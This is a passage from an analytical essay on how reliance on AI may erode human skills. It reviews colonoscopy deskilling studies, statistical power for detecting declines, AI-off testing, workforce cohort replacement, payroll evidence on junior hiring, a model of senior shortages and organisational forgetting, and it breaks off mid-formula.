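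With k at 2.2 and half of the work delegated, the law predicts that the detection rate without AI would fall to about 16% after a year and eventually to 14%, half its starting rate. This prediction is easier to check.

### Lost skill or less attention

A lapse of attention can appear within days, so it would explain the speed of the Polish result better than forgetting does. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

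Other doctors proposed similar mechanisms in letters published in the same issue of the journal. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe endoscopists who are "basically looking for AI markings and not for polyps". A doctor with that habit would have no markings to look for on a day without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the slower version of this change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise the delegated part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter writers consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. Three researchers from the Polish study replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and that better trials should establish whether the effect is real.

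*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors performed at three Norwegian clinics before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind, including an adenoma) of 5 mm or more, which does not require laboratory analysis.

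| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No data |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | No data | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | No data | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors ended with almost the same overall rate as before AI. Three of the six had lower rates and three had higher ones, as one would expect from chance. The inexperienced doctors' overall rate stayed above its starting level, but mainly because the three with the lowest initial rates did few procedures in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the gain almost disappeared, so the AI had helped these doctors while they used it but had taught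 them nothing measurable.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may occur only while doctors are using AI and fade afterward. Their results fit that idea. For the experienced doctors, the average procedure after the AI was removed came about four months after the average procedure with AI, which left plenty of time to recover. But rapid recovery would also fit a real loss of skill, since people usually relearn faster than they learned. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure detection in the first days after removal, when attention could already have returned but a lost skill would not have.

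The Norwegian trial is also less conclusive than it looks. Converted into detection rates, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so it does not exclude a moderate lasting loss. Doctors could also have got worse at finding polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the trial did not count. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results even when it was on, and some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. If the experienced doctors largely ignored the AI, they had little reason to become dependent on it.

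A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), comes closer to the Polish conditions. It covers three years at one centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors performed procedures both with and without AI throughout. The study compared 2,356 procedures of each kind, matched for similar patients, and found no decline in detection without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. It reports that those who already had detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve in their unassisted procedures, and the rest showed no significant change.

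Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve through experience over three years, which could hide some loss. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI had no effect, but such improvement could hardly hide the fall to half of the initial detection rate that the law predicts from the Polish figures. The Japanese result also counts against a general and lasting drop in attention, because these doctors were still using AI during the period when they did their unassisted procedures.

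On this evidence, the fall in adenoma detection in Poland probably reflects reduced attention, the unusual circumstances of that winter or both, with forgetting playing a smaller part. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A department could restore attention with regular AI-free days and feedback on missed growths, without spending years rebuilding skills. The value k = 2.2 is also not a sound basis for forecasting how quickly experienced workers will lose their skills.

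### Six months and longer

Outside colonoscopy, the longer studies provide much less evidence about unassisted performance. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest and 47.8% on the hardest.

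Those last figures show only that participants did worse on harder problems, not that their skills declined. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the scores do not measure unassisted capacity, and there was no control group. Much of the remaining data is self-reported habits and confidence. Scientific American reports a survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry may be justified, but the survey did not measure whether they had lost skills.

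Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year. According to Caosun and Aral's summary of the study, AI decision support made the specialists more productive at first, while their expert judgement gradually dulled. Ehsan and colleagues call this change "intuition rust". The onset delay is meant to capture this kind of slow change in experienced people, but the summary contains no before-and-after scores from which to calculate a rate of loss.

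The longest exposure was to an older technology, an automated accounting system without AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher at Helsinki's Hanken School of Economics, and his colleagues studied accountants who had used the system for more than ten years. When it was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. Inattention is a poor explanation for not knowing how to do a task at all, so this looks like genuine deskilling. But because nobody had tested the accountants during those years, it is unclear when they lost the skills.

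## Why the loss stays hidden while the AI works

The accountants' lost skills became apparent only when they had to work without their automated system. Most performance records, like theirs, combine the work of people and tools, so they can hide a large loss of skill.

### Good results from a weaker reader

In a made-up example, an AI flags 95% of the tumours in a set of mammograms, and a radiologist working alone finds 80%. If their misses are unrelated and the radiologist never dismisses a correct flag, together they miss 5% × 20% = 1% of the tumours. If the radiologist's solo rate later falls to 60%, they miss 5% × 40% = 2%. The radiologist's rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the combined rate in the department's records has fallen by only one. If a software update has meanwhile raised the AI's rate to 97.5%, the records show no change.

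Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, measured this kind of concealment in ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. More than 400 American colleges use its placement test to decide which course new students may take. Students take the test either in a supervised test centre or remotely. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. A college that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought its students were getting better at word problems.

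The analysis uses only the questions that the platform assigned at random, about one in thirty, because an algorithm picks the rest to suit each student. That left 6,698 supervised answers, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also could not see who had used AI. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would push the two results in opposite directions.

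ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the paper in May 2026. The loss took about three and a half years to begin and be detected, even though the platform already included random, supervised questions.

According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), organisations track productivity, satisfaction and turnover, but rarely whether their people's competence is rising or falling. AI companies' usage data have the same gap. The Anthropic Economic Index draws on more than four million conversations with the company's assistant and describes the tasks people bring to it, but not whether they could do those tasks alone. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

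### Waiting for a failure

Where nobody tests people without the AI, the loss shows only when the AI fails or is absent. Better AI makes those occasions rarer, and it may also speed up the loss. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much work to route through an employee who is less productive than its AI. The employee's skill erodes when the AI does the work and grows when the employee stays involved. The share of work that keeps skill level is

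h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ the rate of erosion and φ the rate of learning. Take φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the values behind one of their graphs. If the AI fails 45% of the time, the employee must stay involved in 57% of the work. At a failure rate of 5% the share is 92%, and at 1% it is 98%.

Meanwhile, the firm has less reason to pay to keep the employee involved. It needs the employee as a fallback less often, and every task it routes through the employee lowers output today. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm therefore aims for a lower level of skill if employees cannot change jobs. If they can, it may keep them involved anyway, because people prefer jobs in which they learn.

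The rising share depends on the assumption that people learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues also consider other forms of learning. If people learned simply by working alongside a functioning AI, the same numbers would give a share of 37.5%, however reliable the AI was. Casner suspects that pilots can preserve their skills by following the automation closely, which would support this second assumption. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

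The model also assumes that employers can observe skill. In practice, a worker's skill may go unseen until the AI fails, so the less often it fails, the longer any loss of skill can stay hidden.

Suppose failures serious enough to reveal the loss happen at random, once every five years on average. The expected wait is then five years from when capacity has fallen, no matter how long ago the last failure was. The chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−t/5). Half of departments would wait more than 3.5 years, 37% more than five and 14% more than ten.

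After its onset and response delays, the first imaginary screening department had five years left in its correction window to detect the loss. It would run out of time in 37% of cases if a revealing failure occurred every five years on average, and in 61% if one occurred every ten.

Many AI failures reveal nothing about whether people can still do the work without the AI. During a short outage, staff may postpone the difficult cases, and nobody may count the errors in the cases they handle. A system that goes down twice a year could produce only one informative failure in five years. Errors the AI makes while it is running reveal even less, because people may not know there was an error to catch.

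### What people believe about their own skill

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that workers may not notice their own skills declining. Someone who has stopped doing a task knows they are out of practice, but a surgeon with an AI assistant still operates every week, and the operations go well. If the assistant has been picking out the anatomical landmarks, the surgeon's own ability to find them may have faded without any obvious sign. The argument was theoretical, and Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

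Newer experiments support part of it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. They solved about 13, roughly three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but thought they had solved 16 or 17. People also overestimate themselves without AI, but the researchers' statistical model estimated that the bias was about twice as large with it. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI judged themselves slightly less accurately. The pattern held in a second experiment that paid people for accurate estimates.

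These participants misjudged their results with AI, which is different from misjudging what they could do alone. Koch (2026) connects the two in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of the research. Koch argues that people judge their ability by the quality of the output, so they lose the signal of how far their own skill has fallen. In one experiment Koch describes, people who had worked with an AI that expressed high confidence remained more confident in their own judgement after the AI was removed.

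People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students answered questions, consulted ChatGPT and then answered again. They accepted 62% of its incorrect recommendations, and their sense of how much they had relied on it matched their behaviour poorly. With a short prompt to reflect before the final answer, acceptance fell to 40% and the match improved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people use AI for simple tasks more often than people predict, and that using it increases their overestimate of the time and effort it saves.

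*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students with access to AI while studying estimated its effect on their unaided test scores fairly accurately. They predicted a gain of 3.0 percentage points, and the actual gain was 3.9. Students without access expected a gain of 25.5 points. Experience seems to have corrected the students' expectations, but because AI had helped them slightly, it is unclear whether they would have noticed a loss.

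Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they were already observing deskilling. Because people judge deskilling poorly, these impressions are a reason to test for it but cannot replace a test.

### How many cases it takes to see a fall

Even a department that records unassisted results can miss a real decline, because those results vary by chance. Take the fall in adenoma detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The usual formula for the number of procedures needed in each period, before and after, is

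n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of announcing a change when there is none at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80%. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820

Suppose a doctor does 300 colonoscopies a year, all without AI. The table shows how long the doctor would take to collect enough of them in each period for the Polish fall, a larger fall and a smaller one.

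| Fall in detection rate | Procedures needed in each period | One doctor | 20 doctors pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 17.9% | 250 | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 | 2.7 years | 7 weeks |
| 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,400 | 11 years | 7 months |

A doctor who compared one year with the next would have about a 40% chance of detecting the six-point fall in the Polish study. The study itself, with 795 procedures before and 648 after, had about a 75% chance of detecting a true fall of that size, so a similar study would miss one about a quarter of the time.

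Only procedures done without AI count towards these totals. If doctors use AI in nine out of ten procedures, the second period grows from seven weeks to 16 months for the group and from 2.7 to 27 years for the single doctor. If they use it in every procedure, they never have any that count.

Pooling can hide one doctor's steep decline among nineteen steady colleagues, and a pooled decline doesn't show who needs help. The formula also assumes that the patients stay similar and that the doctors change by similar amounts. If either assumption is wrong, the department needs data from more procedures.

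A graded score gives more information than a yes-or-no result. In *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people who had been told to adopt an AI's output almost unchanged then wrote an essay without AI. Raters scored their reasoning 0.28 standard deviations below that of people who had not used AI. The groups had 225 and 212 members, and detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 200 people per group.

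### Testing without the AI

Departments can test for lost skill before a failure reveals it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" assessments and a drift rate, which is the change in unassisted performance divided by the time between two tests. A negative rate means people are getting worse at working without AI. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but the idea is simple enough to use.

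If a department tests every year, a fall in capacity at a random moment happens six months before the next test on average. A test with 80% power misses one fall in five, and waiting another year or more to catch those falls raises the average delay to nine months, compared with five years for the random failures above. In the second imaginary department, yearly tests would cut the total delay from twelve years to less than seven, well inside the correction window.

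For a group of 20 colonoscopists, 820 unassisted procedures a year is 41 each, or 14% of their work. Once the Polish centres had AI, their detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without. If the AI accounted for that whole difference, 820 unassisted procedures would leave about 24 patients with adenomas that doctors using AI would have found. The employer pays for the lost output, and if the doctors leave, other employers get some of the benefit.

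A department can avoid the risk to patients by testing radiologists on old images whose outcome is known. It can also include more tumours than an ordinary day would bring, which makes the test more informative. However, people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual, which would hide the kind of lapse in attention that probably contributed to the Polish result.

Doctors can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Every case then provides an unassisted result, and the patient still benefits from the AI. Singh and colleagues list this among the measures that institutions already use. This method takes extra time, and it suits mammograms better than colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths on the live video. It also produces no data on cases that the AI closes alone.

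Tests without AI need supervision. Liu and Guo's team told 328 people to write without AI and excluded 69 of them because their work showed signs of AI use. Supervision is expensive, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that requiring it everywhere would burden poorly funded institutions most. Testing a random sample would cost less.

Testing doctors one by one also produces false alarms. A department that tests 20 doctors separately every year at the 5% level should expect to find a decline that is not there about once every two years. Riva and colleagues recommend using unassisted tests to monitor the organisation rather than to screen individuals, which would also give staff less reason to fear the tests.

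Existing rules mostly preserve practice rather than measure skill. Macnamara and colleagues report that, after near misses and other signs that manual skills were declining, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots periodically fly by hand, which keeps them in practice but doesn't produce a score. Some institutions require a minimum number of unaided cases before giving someone access to AI, and Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before using AI. The unaided cases could provide a baseline, but someone would still have to measure skill again later to detect a loss.

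Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner told Communications of the ACM that organisations should track human capacity as well as technical capacity. One factor in their framework is employees' confidence in using AI, which could stay high while unassisted skill falls. Supervised college placement tests come closer to what is needed, because they measure skill without AI and students need the score to enter certain courses. But students take these tests when they start college, whereas an employer would have to keep testing people throughout their careers.

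## How long it takes for experienced workers to be replaced

Even if workers were tested yearly without AI, never-skilling, in which newcomers who rely on AI never learn a skill, would be slow to show up in the average score. Newcomers make up only a small part of any workforce, and people who learned the job before AI keep the average high until they retire. Cohort replacement is the change in a workforce as older workers leave and people trained differently take their places. It can lower average skill even if nobody forgets anything, but it can take decades because its speed depends mainly on how long careers last.

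### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that careers last 40 years and that an occupation has the same number of people at every stage. Each year, one worker in 40, or 2.5%, leaves and a newcomer takes their place. If AI changes how newcomers train, half of the workforce will still have the old training 20 years later.

Suppose also that newcomers only ever reach 60% of the old skill level, while experienced workers keep theirs. Each year, 2.5% of the workforce gives way to people whose skill is 40 percentage points lower, so average skill falls by 0.025 × 40 = 1 percentage point a year. In symbols, the average after t years, as a share of the old level, is

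average skill = 1 − (1 − s) × t/L

where s is the newcomers' skill and L is the length of a career in years. The table uses the same invented figures.

| Years since training changed | Workers trained before AI | Average skill, everyone | Average skill, people with 20 or more years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 30 | 25% | 70% | 80% |
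| 40 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

The number of entry-level workers falls immediately, but the more experienced half of the workforce does not shrink for 20 years. After that, it shrinks twice as fast as the workforce as a whole. These experienced workers are often the people who handle the hardest cases and teach the others.

If the loss that matters is a fifth of average skill, the onset delay in this example is 20 years. It would be ten years in an occupation where people stay for 20 years instead of 40. Even if newcomers learned nothing, average skill in the 40-year occupation would take eight years to fall by a fifth. By comparison, under Caosun and Aral's law at its illustrative rate, one worker who delegates half the job loses a fifth of their skill in 1.7 years. If AI also weakens the skills of experienced workers, the average falls sooner than the table shows.

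A department could find the problem much earlier by comparing newcomers with previous newcomers at the same stage, but only if someone kept the earlier group's scores. If individual test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a handful of people in each group is enough to detect a 40-point gap, while detecting a one-point fall in the overall average over one year would require testing about 3,500 people each year.

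Real workforces are less even than this. Replacement speeds up when a large generation retires within a few years. It is also faster in growing occupations, because they take in more newcomers.

### What American payrolls show

The example assumes that newcomers keep arriving in the usual numbers, but they may not be in the American jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks. It then compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three.

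Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the comparison group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave 13% and 16% as their main results, but those figures came from a different method and aren't comparable with these. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

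Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The decline is largest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and there is no such pattern where they mainly use it to support their own work.

These figures count jobs and do not measure skill. But many people learn an occupation in their first job, so taking on fewer newcomers now probably means fewer experienced workers later. The figures also show that a change appears sooner among newcomers than in total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, against 6% for the whole sample, a difference few people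 would have seen as a warning.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 percentage points to nine. That could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could equally mean that AI is best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

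Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. About 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since the mid-2020 peak only reversed that boom. But the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had been reversed, and it was steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

A bigger difficulty is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by only two in the American Community Survey, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The two agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than average, so some young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational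 Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) mentions anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. In the paper's model, this could still reduce the future supply of experts, because juniors lose access to the most productive mentors.

### Is it AI or the business cycle?

European evidence suggests AI has played a smaller part. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, European Central Bank economists Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) estimated how youth employment in the euro area normally moves with economic growth, and found little weakness that growth didn't explain. Youth employment had grown unusually fast in 2022 and 2023, and its slight weakness since late 2024 looks like a return to normal.

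The exception was information and communication technology, where the number of workers under 25 fell by 18.6% between early 2023 and early 2026, more than the sector's own growth can explain. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva say the evidence is not yet sufficient to attribute the wider pattern to AI or remote work. They note that Lambert and Schindler attribute weaker early-career hiring in the United States to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their data for remote work, the 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points.

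The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds in its yearly employment report (2026) that young graduates' unemployment has been rising relative to everyone else's since before the pandemic in every country it analysed. It concludes that the role of language models "appears to be limited" so far. *Young people, labour markets and AI* (OECD, 2026) adds that hiring for AI-related work is growing.

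Firms expect more of an effect. In a survey of managers published in November, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected AI to increase it. Of large firms in the information economy, 43% expected a reduction. "No effect" was still the most common answer overall, and the survey counts firms rather than jobs, so a few fast-growing employers could offset many small cuts.

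Young people's prospects have probably worsened in some exposed office jobs, with AI as one of several causes. But how long the weakness lasts matters more for cohort replacement. If the 19% shortfall were a cut in the yearly intake of the 40-year occupation and lasted only three years, the workforce would be short by 3 × 2.5% × 19%, or about 1.4%. If the cut were permanent, the workforce would be 9.5% smaller after 20 years and eventually 19% smaller. The first three years of data would look the same in both cases.

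### How late a smaller intake is felt

The lag is easy to see in medicine because training is long and follows fixed stages. An American radiologist typically spends four years in medical school, one in an internship and four in a radiology residency. A student who starts in 2027 can therefore practise independently in 2036.

Suppose that from 2027 a fifth fewer students start training to become radiologists, and that radiologists work for 30 years after qualifying. The smaller intake doesn't affect the number of radiologists until 2036. After that, each smaller class leaves the profession short by another 0.67% (a fifth of a thirtieth). The shortage reaches 5% in the middle of 2043, more than 16 years after the cut.

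If medical schools restore the old intake that same day, small classes keep graduating for another nine years, and the shortage grows to 11%. The shortage then lasts until those classes retire, unless the schools train more people than they used to. If young doctors instead turn away from radiology at the end of medical school, the first effect appears after five years rather than nine, and recovery also takes five years.

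The Brookings commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) gives a similar figure for companies, arguing that if a firm does not hire juniors today, it will lack seniors in 15 years, but it gives no calculation for that figure. Hiring from competitors works only while they keep training people, which no single firm can ensure, and outside hires will not know the firm's clients and history. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes the same argument about software, where today's junior developers are the future maintainers and architects.

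### A model of a firm that runs out of seniors

Catrinescu calculated dates for such a shortage by extending Caosun and Aral's law from one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors. The firm starts in November 2022 with half of its tasks codified, meaning people have written down enough about them for AI to do most of the work. Juniors do these tasks, and seniors do the other half, which depends on tacit knowledge, the judgement people pick up through experience.

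A junior joins with a fifth of a senior's full skill and counts as a senior on reaching 90%, which took 10.4 years before AI. Only one kind of practice leads there, namely working without AI on tasks that AI does not cover. The rate at which the firm forms new seniors, compared with 2022, is therefore

number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × share of tasks AI does not cover

with each factor measured relative to 2022. By 2035, in the baseline version, the firm has 96% as many juniors as at the start, after a low point in 2027. They do 43% of their work without AI. The uncovered tasks have shrunk from 50% of the total to 43%, which is 87% of what they were. Multiplying gives 0.96 × 0.43 × 0.87 = 0.36, so the firm forms new seniors at little more than a third of its old rate.

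Catrinescu emphasises that juniors have less work to practise on as AI improves, but delegation causes nearly all of the fall in the rate in the baseline. If the juniors used no AI, the rate in 2035 would be 98% of its old level, partly because the firm would need more juniors.

Meanwhile, 5% of seniors retire each year. For some time the firm still has enough seniors, and even lets some go, because AI makes each one about 19% more productive. In 2032 it begins to have fewer than it needs. By 2035 it has 6.8 seniors for every ten it had in 2022 and needs 7.2.

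In 2035 the seniors can handle about 94% of the uncovered work, which leaves 2.6% of all the firm's tasks to juniors. The juniors' average skill is 0.39, or 43% of the senior threshold of 0.9, so the firm loses 57% of the value of that work. This loss is equivalent to 1.5% of the firm's tasks in 2035 and 9% by 2050.

By 2035, a team that began with ten seniors and about 14 juniors has 41% less senior time available for work that AI cannot do, and bringing an average junior up to senior level would take nine years instead of about five. Yet there is little reason to worry in the firm's accounts, because the yearly wage bill, including AI subscriptions, is €367,000 lower than in 2022, while the lost work is worth about €26,000.

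### What the dates depend on

These are results from a model, and many of its inputs are assumptions. Catrinescu reports how the losses change under other assumptions:

| Version of the model | Tasks lost in 2035 | Tasks lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| The firm's AI also learns from its own seniors | 0% | 2.0% |
| AI vendors absorb tacit work twice as fast | 0.2% | 7.1% |
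| 60% of work is specific to the firm, instead of 40% | 4.3% | 14.9% |
| AI agents make heavy delegation pay off more | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Managers require AI for 90% of work | 8.4% | 23.0% |

Nobody has measured how fast AI takes over tacit work. The baseline assumes that vendors' models take over a tenth of the remaining shared tacit work each year, minus what becomes outdated, and that the firm's AI learns nothing from the firm's own seniors. Catrinescu made the second assumption because most firms seem to discard their experts' corrections. If AI takes over tacit work faster, the firm needs fewer seniors, so the shortage comes later (in 2041 in the table's second version). The firm also has even less senior time for work that AI cannot do.

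In the model, senior workers keep their full skill. If they also lost skill, each could do less, and the shortage would probably come before 2032. Catrinescu considers this a real omission and cites the Polish colonoscopy study, though forgetting probably played only a small part in that result.

Retirement has a large influence on the date. As a rough check, suppose the firm's formation of seniors dropped to 36% of the old rate immediately and the firm dismissed nobody. The number of seniors, as a share of the original, would then be

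0.36 + 0.64 × e^(−0.05t)

and it would reach the 72% that the firm needs after 11.5 years, in 2034. That is close to the model's date. With retirements at 2.5% a year instead of 5%, it would take 23 years. Catrinescu assumed the 5%, which corresponds to senior careers of 20 years.

The firm in the model also cannot recruit seniors from elsewhere, and its demand and wages stay constant. By mid-2026 it has lost 7% to 14% of its seniors, depending on the version of the model, whereas experienced employment in exposed jobs has held steady or grown in the payroll data. Real firms therefore seem to have a larger reserve of seniors than the modelled firm, although growing firms also need more seniors.

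The model may underestimate how much juniors learn, because in it they learn nothing from work done with AI. Customer support agents kept some of their gains during AI outages, which suggests that people do learn from such work, at least in that kind of job.

### Rebuilding the first step of the career

Some employers are trying to maintain their supply of future senior workers. Catrinescu cites IBM's announcement that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. IBM rewrote the jobs to include less coding and more customer contact, explicitly to secure future senior staff. It will take years to see whether these jobs produce senior engineers.

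In Catrinescu's formula, more juniors can make up for less practice. At the baseline level of delegation for 2035, a firm would need about 2.7 times as many juniors as in 2022 to produce seniors at the old rate. If the juniors worked entirely without AI, 15% more would be enough.

IBM's plan does not yet look like part of a general recovery in entry-level hiring. In figures collected by Catrinescu, American employers' hiring plans for 2026 graduates improved from a 2.4% cut in the autumn to a 5.6% increase in the spring. But entry-level advertisements on the job site Indeed were 7.5% lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while advertisements for senior jobs were 14.7% higher. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. Employers that hire these applicants fill junior posts without training future senior workers.

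Firms can also change what juniors do. In another version of the model, juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work without AI, and the number of seniors stays within 2% of what the firm needs until 2050. Quality starts out lower than in the baseline but is higher by 2050. The firm loses 4.1% of its tasks in 2035, compared with 1.5% in the baseline, and 4.7% in 2050, compared with 9.1%. Because the benefit comes so late, a manager who will move on in three years has little reason to choose this approach.

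AI might instead shorten the training. A Brookings commentary describes the hope that AI could give everyone a personal tutor. Benjamin Bloom found that personal tutoring raised students' results by about two standard deviations over group teaching. But the commentary argues that most people use AI to get answers, and that a product that withheld them would lose customers. Employers could still choose an AI tutor for their own staff, although the one in Bastani's trial did not speed up learning.

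If juniors did learn 50% faster, Catrinescu's 10.4 years from entry to senior would shrink to about seven, and a firm could fix a shortage sooner after noticing it. In medicine the gain would be smaller at first, because the rules set the length of a residency in years. Unless those rules change, faster learning could make the radiologists who qualify in 2036 better, but wouldn't let them qualify sooner.

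## How organisations and communities lose what they know

A hospital or a factory depends on what its staff know, but also on its records, on routines that no one person could reproduce, and on people knowing whom to ask. Counting senior workers therefore measures only part of an organisation's knowledge. Organisational forgetting is the loss of this know-how through disuse, staff turnover or lost records. Economists have estimated its speed in a few industries, with estimates ranging from a half-life of about ten weeks to no forgetting at all. Communities that share knowledge in public, as programmers do, can also lose it if their members stop adding to it.

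### Where the knowledge is

Organisations lose knowledge when people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay (Argote, 2013, *Organizational Forgetting*). People hold the knowledge that is hardest to write down. For example, a good radiologist may see that something is wrong with an image before being able to say what. Knowledge of a routine is spread across a team, and each member may know only their own steps. Records contain what somebody thought worth writing down. Relationships help a newcomer find the one colleague who remembers why the department gave up on a certain scanner.

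An organisation can own equipment without having the knowledge to use it. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut retells how Moses Brown bought a copy of a British spinning machine in New England. Its builders had seen the original but did not know how to operate it. The machine did not produce properly until Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in Britain, arrived and repaired it.

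Staff departures and AI probably damage these stores of knowledge in different ways:

| Where the knowledge is | Experienced staff leave | AI takes over the process and the staff stay |
|---|---|---|
| People | It leaves with them, except for what they taught others | It fades with disuse |
| Routines | They survive if enough colleagues still follow them | They lapse, because nobody performs the steps |
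| Records | They survive, but newcomers may not understand them | They survive, but go out of date unless someone maintains them |
| Relationships | They break | They weaken if people ask the AI instead of each other |

Whether staff leave or AI takes over their work, records last best, but they often omit the reasons for a decision. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a study of the Olympics, notes that these reasons can be lost quickly when one project team hands over to the next. A switch to AI is also easier to overlook than a departure, because everyone who used to do the work is still on the payroll and a manager could easily assume that the organisation can still do it.

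### Reading forgetting from costs

The best-known studies of organisational forgetting do not test what anyone knows. They infer it from the labour that goes into each ship or aircraft. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that aircraft take less labour as a manufacturer builds more of them, and engineers came to expect a fall of 20% with every doubling of the total built. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes this learning curve as

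L = A × E^β

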